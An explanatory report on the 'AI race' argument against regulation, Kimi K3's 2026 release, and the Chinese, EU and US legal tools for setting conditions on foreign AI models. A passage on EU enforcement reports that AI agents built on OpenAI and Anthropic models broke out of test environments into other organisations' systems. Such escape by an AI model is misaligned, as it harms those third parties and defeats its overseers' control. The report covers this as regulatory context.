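# Safety standards for imported AI models, and the argument that restraint at home hands the lead to foreign rivals

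## The race argument and what it assumes

The race argument is the claim that a country should not restrain its artificial intelligence (AI) developers, because foreign rivals will not hold back and will then win. In practice the country is the United States and the rival is China. American executives, investors and officials have made the argument since about 2017, first against limits on technologies such as facial recognition, later against mandatory safety tests, and in 2026 against proposals to slow the most advanced work. "Winning" can mean that foreign companies take customers from the regulated ones, or that a foreign country is the first to build the most powerful systems. People on both sides tend to treat these outcomes as the same, but evidence about one often has little bearing on the other.

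### Models and their makers

The dispute concerns general-purpose models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an online interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the large American developers are Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

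80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, divides Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance) and a handful of startups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, is also a startup. Most of these companies release their best models as open weights, which has made the models popular abroad, including in the United States, but has made it hard for the companies to earn money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

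People usually measure the capability gap between the two countries as the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. Most estimates put China four to nine months behind in mid-2026. A follower can shorten the gap through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### The release of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It immediately took first place in a ranking by Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites and apps. NDTV reported that it was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3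 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

K3's results on broader measurements were less dramatic than the headline. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, placed K3 third on its index, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI itself wrote in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed those two overall and that users would notice the difference.

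The price also needs a closer look, because "cheap Chinese models" carry much of the weight in the race argument. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $4 for its previous model. Artificial Analysis worked out what an average task in its tests cost with each model:

| Model | Developer | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.04 |
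| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $0.04 |

K3 thus costs about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. The very cheap Chinese models were weaker. K3's weights are free, but the hardware to run it well costs $4 million to $6 million per rack, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

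The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off an argument in Washington within a day. David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's "AI czar" and still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) suggested that his post could be read as a reply to that proposal. Other officials instead accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which Moonshot denies.

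K3 only partly supports Sacks's conclusion. The approval gates he warned of were still proposals. President Trump had signed an order in June, but it set up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Moonshot had therefore closed in on American developers before they had to pass any federal gate. The release supports the race argument's claim that a Chinese rival is close enough to benefit from an American delay, but it doesn't show how much delay a safety rule would cause.

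### Two arguments under one name

Set out in premises, the market version of the race argument runs as follows.

1. Safety rules make domestic models dearer, later or less useful.
2. Foreign models offered in the same markets do not have to meet those rules.
3. Customers regard the foreign models as good substitutes, and enough of them switch.
4. Losing those customers does more harm than the rules prevent.

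The capability version shares the opening thought and then goes somewhere else.

5. Safety rules slow the growth of frontier capabilities at home.
6. Foreign developers keep up their own speed when the leaders slow down.
7. The slowdown lasts long enough to use up the leaders' whole lead.
8. Whoever first reaches the most powerful systems gains a lasting advantage, and a foreign winner would be worse than the dangers that the slowdown reduces.

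Both versions of the race argument conclude that the country should leave its developers alone. Either version fails if one of its premises is false. If a premise is partly true, restraint still helps foreign rivals, but less than the argument claims.

Premise 2, that foreign models escape the rules, depends on what governments are able and willing to do. An American agency cannot license a training run in Beijing, but it may be able to control which models companies offer and use in the United States. An admission standard would do this by setting safety or security requirements that a model must meet before anyone may offer or use it in the country, wherever its developer is. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes such a standard, with the same tests for American and Chinese models. If the standard is lawful and enforceable, premise 2 is false in the country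 that adopts it. Enforcement would be harder for open-weight models, because a company can download one and run it on its own machines without dealing with the developer. The premise would still be true in third countries, where American and Chinese companies compete for customers whom no American rule protects. According to Axios, the Trump administration faces a dilemma because restrictions on Chinese models could shield American companies at home "while ceding users abroad".

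The evidence from 2026 on whether customers would switch (premise 3) was mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, had been moving what its technology chief called "lower-level work" to Kimi for better quality at lower cost. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described a wider shift from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones, which had begun before K3. This shift began without a federal testing requirement, so such a rule could at most add to a movement that price had already started. Supply also limited how many customers could switch. NDTV reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions less than two days after launch because demand had nearly exhausted its computing capacity.

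An admission standard does very little to answer the capability version of the race argument, because a Chinese developer shut out of the American market loses some revenue but can keep training. That version depends on how much of the follower's speed comes from the leader. If Chinese developers advance partly by distilling American models, then an American slowdown slows them as well, and premise 6 is false to that extent. Premise 7 depends on the size of the gap compared with the length of the delay. Premise 8 combines a forecast about the technology with a judgement about the Chinese government, so no benchmark will settle it.

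People who reject the forecast can still accept the market version of the race argument. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) "a distraction". For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Under that definition, the goal is market share, and the argument doesn't require a point at which the race ends.

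### How the argument entered politics

The fullest history of the argument is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming academic paper. It begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

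A year later, Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument against regulation. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who work under different rules. His point was mostly about business. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of a larger danger in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he called Chinese "global dominance" the single greatest risk of AI.

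By 2024 the argument had become a campaign tool. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements on the same theme, and its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and linked every proposal to China, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million, in part to oppose policies that "enable China to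 gain global AI superiority".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language in the submissions of Google and Anthropic, and concluded that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Officials in Washington also had their own fears about China. Senior Biden officials privately told Axios reporters that they weighed every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch", a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The Biden administration responded by restricting exports of advanced chips to hold China back, while the Trump administration has mainly used the race as a reason to remove rules at home.

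Sacks has argued most consistently for the second policy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he put the American lead at three to six months. In June 2026, warning against "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, he put it at six to nine months and said, "So really, every month counts." By his own figures the lead had grown, but his advice had not changed. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, took from Reuters that September.

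### Interest and belief

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Transformer's co-authors on the forthcoming paper, has made the sharpest case against the race story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) approvingly quotes his conclusion that the idea of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his view, the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. These publications all rely on the same researcher, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

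Still, Transformer gives concrete evidence about Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a state-led AGI programme would need. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, though with far less money than their American counterparts. The policy evidence weakens the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI, and with it some of the urgency in premise 8. It weakens the rest of the argument less, because the market version never required China to want AGI, and Moonshot came close to the frontier without a national AGI programme.

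80,000 Hours also questions whether people who make the race argument are consistent. Those who say every month counts would presumably want China cut off from American chips, yet some of the loudest have pushed to sell it more. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" and argues for keeping Chinese developers on American hardware. Sacks worked to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy; he says ethics officials had cleared this. The charge of inconsistency is strong against the capability version of the argument, because chips are what Chinese developers most lack. It is weaker against Sacks's market version, which counts Chinese models running on American chips as a partial success.

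A conclusion can be true even if its advocates stand to gain from it, and Transformer grants that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the clearest example of someone who accepts the race argument and wants regulation anyway, though he also has a commercial interest, since limits on Chinese developers would hurt Anthropic's competitors. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He explained that one law could cover all American companies, but nothing comparable binds the United States and China.

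Amodei proposed using part of the lead to make AI systems safe. If America were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that for safety work and still be first, and export controls on chips would lengthen the lead. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He still held that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more, he wrote, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

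This version of the capability argument includes a number, which makes it much more useful than "every month counts". Sacks's slogan rules out any delay, while Amodei's rule allows a short one and gives a way to calculate it. In his 2025 example, the delay is a quarter of the lead, or about two months if the lead is six to nine months. The calculation also assumes premise 6. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, the permissible delay would be longer than the lead.

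Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. The policies on offer implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks this is because the worry now rests on other Chinese strengths, such as electricity, engineers and data, rather than on the gap in models. Each of these strengths sounds alarming, but most would not matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but its developers are short of advanced chips to run on it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian argues that unless someone specifies how large a lead would be enough, "get ahead first" can be used to oppose slowing down at any level of Chinese capability.

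## Countries that already set conditions on foreign models

China and the European Union already apply rules to both foreign and domestic models, contrary to the assumption behind the market version of the race argument that foreign models escape the rules domestic ones have to obey. In China, a provider must file its service with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. The EU's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. In 2025, several other governments restricted the Chinese app DeepSeek, mostly under data protection and government security rules that predate the app.

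China's tests mainly cover what a chatbot may say. Italy and South Korea acted over personal data, and Taiwan and Australia over the security of government computers. None of these measures shows whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power company's network or escape its developer's control. Proposals for an American admission standard, such as the one in Just Security, focus on such dangerous capabilities. Among the regimes covered here, only the EU's legally requires developers to test for them.

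### China's filing regime

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only internally or for research does not have to file. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could be used for social mobilisation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. A public chatbot can easily meet that description.

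The provider must then file its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its generative service with the CAC's provincial office, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026* as a "dual filing" requirement. A company that only builds an app on a model with a completed filing has less to do because it can register the app with the local regulator.

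China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the content of the security assessment in TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that a later national standard builds on. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider, or an assessor it hires, must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate set contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of the time. The model also fails if it refuses more than 5% of a set of permitted questions.

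The test in TC260-003 has pass marks, but hardly any of it concerns dangerous capabilities. TC260-003 asks providers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but sets no pass mark for them. A model could therefore score highly and still be very good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

A company must complete a filing before it can lawfully offer a covered service to the Chinese public. If a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the Interim Measures allow the CAC to have other agencies block it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that the filing process has become a licensing regime. In his account, it began as a light duty to register products already on the market, and officials then started to withhold approval until a model's safety and ideology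 satisfied them. He writes for the James Madison Institute, a think tank, and uses the example to warn the White House against vetting models before release. The warning has some force, because an agency that can keep a product off the market can demand almost anything in return for approval when the law sets few limits on its grounds for refusal, as is the case with a standard as broad as "core socialist values".

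The number of registered services has kept growing under the regime. The CAC had registered 64 generative services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 services by the end of 2025, plus 435 apps that had taken the lighter route. Another 48 services completed the process in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert recorded 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868. These figures count only completed filings, not companies that the CAC turned away or that gave up, so they don't measure how hard the test is to pass.

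When Sacks complained in January 2025 that Biden's executive order restrained American companies without regard to China, China's filing regime had required a check before public launch for well over a year. The Chinese check had a different purpose from Biden's order, but the Chinese companies that were catching up with American ones had to go through it.

Just Security describes the CAC's screening as a condition for every developer, "foreign or domestic". According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), China has not approved a single American model, but American companies officially do not serve users in China. There is no sign that they applied, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence of how the CAC would treat an application. TC260-003 did create an obstacle by requiring companies that built a service on someone else's model to use one that had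 completed the filing. This ruled out running a Chinese app on an American model that had not been filed.

In practice, many Chinese researchers and company experts used American models through proxy servers abroad, and MacCarthy says the authorities tacitly tolerated this. By July 2026 the authorities had become stricter and were telling users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. He also reports that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. He thinks the existing review would be easy to adapt to safety tests. If China adapted it this way, it would have the kind of admission standard that matters to the race argument, covering both its own developers and foreign ones.

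### Why the EU's AI Act reaches a company in Beijing

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, whether the provider is established in the EU or in a third country. Supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity counts even if the model is free, so a Chinese developer that gives its weights to European businesses isn't exempt just because it doesn't charge for them.

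A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market (Article 54). The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for the authorities and answers their questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the law, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission therefore has someone inside the EU to deal with, although the company and most of its assets may be in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

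Every provider of a general-purpose model must, in principle, prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of these models must address: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, the harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

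The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer carries out. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek published both numbers for V3, the model on which it built R1. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. So the model behind the biggest Chinese AI scare of 2025 would have fallen outside the presumption.

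Under the Act, the AI Office can also designate a model based on what it can do, according to an official whose comments the law firm Pinsent Masons published in July 2025. The official acknowledged that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. This power matters for imported models because Chinese developers are short of chips and work hard to use less compute, so a rule based only on compute would tend to miss them. But the AI Office has to examine a model and justify its decision to designate it, while a compute threshold starts the process automatically.

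Open-weight models get only limited relief. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the Commission exempts open-source models from some documentation duties under certain conditions, but never those with systemic risk, and that the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory. Article 54 also spares qualifying open-source providers from appointing a representative, with the same exception for systemic risk. If Kimi K3 is above the compute threshold or the AI Office designates it as a systemic-risk model, publishing the weights does not exempt Moonshot from the safety duties.

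The EU's system is looser than China's in that it does not require approval before a model is released. The provider evaluates its own model, with outside experts for the most capable ones, and may then put it on the market. Most of the large American developers have agreed to show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. A company that stays out of the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

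The EU also has separate content rules. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the ban. A regulator can show a breach by pointing to the images, but dangerous capability is harder to establish because someone has to find out what a determined user could do with the model.

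### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. For the first year the Commission could not compel anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has had a ladder of powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as designed to escalate in sequence:

1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can require documents and information.
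2. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access through an API or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to help.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns.

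The office is small for the job. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies such as the American developer OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Several of those companies could assign more people than that to a single model.

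The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. His firm acts as a representative for AI providers, so he has first-hand knowledge but also a commercial interest in telling foreign companies that they need one. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

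Mondaq puts the second set alone at more than 30 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke of about 10 companies in the safety group and about 20 in the copyright group. She also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, but didn't say which Chinese companies or whether any of them had received the safety questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that every company had answered the safety requests by November.

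The Commission has pressed American companies hardest because, during the summer, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. Both had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. The Commission will probably know even less about incidents at a developer that, unlike these two, doesn't cooperate with it.

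By late November, enforcement had not visibly gone beyond questions. None of the published accounts reports a withdrawal, a restriction or a fine against any American or Chinese provider under the AI Act's model rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with the remaining enforcement steps, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. The letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Commission has started to do this by setting up its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models directly, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

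The EU has shown that a government can write one set of safety rules for domestic and foreign models, and that companies outside its territory will answer its letters. It has not yet shown that it can take a model off the market, and trying would be politically risky. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". An order against an American model could bring the same reaction.

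### The 2025 measures against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and governments acted within days. They didn't need an AI law because data protection authorities could already stop a company from misusing personal data, and ministries already decided which software their officials could install.

| Place | Ground | What the measure covered | What happened |
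|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Personal data | The company's use of Italian users' data; the app disappeared from app stores | DeepSeek claimed that European law did not apply to it |
| South Korea | Personal data | New downloads of the app | Downloads resumed in April 2025 after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy |
| Berlin, Germany | Transfer of personal data to China | The app in Apple's and Google's stores | The regulator left the decision on removal to Apple and Google |
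| Taiwan | Information security | Use by public bodies and critical infrastructure | A ban for those users only |
| Australia | Government security | DeepSeek products on federal government devices and systems | A ban for those users only |

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority disagreed and on 30 January 2025 ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads of the app in mid-February but let existing users keep using it. This time DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law, appointed a local representative and revised its policy. Downloads resumed after about two months.

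The Berlin case shows most clearly how a regulator can act against a company beyond its reach. In May 2025 Meike Kamp, the city's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to meet the rules for sending data outside the EU or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither. Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată din magazinele Apple* quotes her as saying that DeepSeek had offered no convincing evidence that China protected German users' data to European standards. Kamp could have fined DeepSeek, but she decided against it because she had no way to collect the money in China. Instead, she notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content, which the EU's Digital Services Act required them to review, as Mint's *DeepSeek puts user data at risk* reported. Pressure on Apple and Google can work even though a fine on DeepSeek would not, because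 both companies have a lot to lose in Europe.

Bans on government devices are simpler because they do not require the foreign company's cooperation. At the end of January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies not to use DeepSeek because information could leak across the border. On 4 February, Australia's home affairs department ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products from federal devices and systems. The Netherlands also banned the app on government devices, according to Mediafax. These orders left private companies and households free to use the service.

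All of these decisions were based on where data goes and who might see it, and a DeepSeek model with no dangerous capabilities would have met the same response. They are therefore little evidence of whether a government could keep out an unsafe model. The legal ground also determined how far each measure could reach. The Italian, Korean and German cases concerned an app that sent users' words to servers in China. Kamp's complaint did not cover DeepSeek's downloadable weights, which anyone in Berlin could still run on a computer that sent nothing to China.

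## What United States law allows

No federal law requires AI models to undergo a safety test, so the American government can't keep a model out for failing one, though it has several legal ways to keep out software because it comes from China. Under the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

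The lack of a domestic standard matters more than the weakness of any single legal tool, because it leaves officials with no neutral standard to apply to imports. To act against Kimi K3 or its successors, they have to use powers that depend on who made the product. How much those powers cover depends on whether an American company uses a hosted service or runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

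### Commerce's power over technology from foreign adversaries

The strongest existing tool is the Commerce Department's programme on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which President Trump created by executive order in May 2019. Commerce can prohibit Americans from buying, importing, installing or using technology if its maker is under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China, and the transaction poses an unacceptable security risk. It can also allow a transaction with conditions. Before it bans a particular company's product, it must send the company an initial decision and give it 30 days to respond.

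Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Commerce could use this power to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or routing traffic to Chinese APIs. One of the two precedents it cites is Commerce's June 2024 ban on antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Commerce reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to a user's system, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product worked. A similar order against Moonshot would rest on the company's ties to the Chinese security services, and K3's test results would hardly matter.

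The Kaspersky order stopped new sales in July 2024 and updates at the end of September. Commerce did not penalise people who kept using their copies, and had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar order could end Moonshot's API business in the United States and stop American cloud companies from offering K3. But model weights keep working without updates, so a bank that had already downloaded K3 could run it for years.

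The other precedent covers a whole category of products. In January 2025 Commerce prohibited certain Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, including software that links a car to outside networks or drives it. The rule took less than 11 months from the first public notice to the final text. With a category rule for AI, Commerce would not have to build a separate case against each developer. Just Security suggests that test results could determine which models, developers and uses such a rule restricts. Commerce could then allow a Chinese model that tested well, which is about as close as existing law comes to an admission standard. The rule would still apply only to models from adversary countries, so an American model would stay on sale even if its test results were as poor as those of a restricted Chinese model.

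The vehicle rule is an awkward template for restricting open weights because it exempts most open-source software whose human-readable source code is fully available. K3's weights are not human-readable code, so the exemption probably would not cover them, but Commerce would still have to explain why it was treating open models more harshly than open code.

Moonshot's licence makes K3 easier to restrict than some other Chinese models. Any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. A large American cloud provider would therefore need a contract with a Chinese company, and Commerce can clearly prohibit that. The National Law Review notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host the model without contacting Z.ai. Commerce could argue that Z.ai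 still has a legal interest in the model, but that is a weaker connection than a contract.

### Emergency powers and the exception for information

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Most American sanctions are based on the Act. In July 2026 officials floated an emergency declaration covering commercial dealings in Chinese AI models, according to Just Security. The ICTS programme also draws its authority from IEEPA, so any limit on the Act applies to the programme too.

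One limit in the Act could protect AI models. The president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, in any format or medium. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994, with books, films, photographs and compact discs in mind.

Courts relied on the exception to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and Commerce then listed the prohibited transactions. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings, such as app-store distribution and hosting. In *TikTok v. Trump*, the federal district court in Washington found that cutting off those services would indirectly regulate the videos and messages that users exchange. It blocked the ban on new downloads in September and the remaining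 prohibitions in December. A court in Pennsylvania reached a similar result in a case that TikTok creators had brought. The Biden administration withdrew the orders in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on these decisions.

The WeChat ban failed for a different reason. A federal magistrate judge in San Francisco halted it in September 2020 because it raised serious free-speech questions for Chinese-speaking Americans, many of whom had no real substitute for the app. She said an obvious narrower alternative was to bar WeChat from government devices, as Australia had done.

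In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling left the power to block transactions in place, and the case was not about the exception for information. An order against Chinese models would therefore depend mainly on whether a model counts as informational material.

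There is a reasonable argument that downloaded weights qualify for the exception, because they are a finished, published file and the statute applies regardless of format. The government would answer that the file is a working machine, valued for the tasks it performs rather than for anything a person could learn by looking at it. The argument is weaker for a hosted service, because the Treasury's sanctions rules apply the exception only to works that are already complete, and a hosted model composes a new answer to each request. If courts followed the Treasury's reading, the exception would protect the weights better than it protects Moonshot's API, even though the weights are already harder to control.

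Congress can avoid the problem by passing a new statute, as it did with TikTok in April 2024. The law prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Apart from TikTok and its owner's other products, the law covers large services on which users share content with one another, so it does not automatically extend to chatbots. The statute also did not guarantee enforcement. Trump declined to enforce the ban for a year while he arranged a sale.

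### Procurement bans

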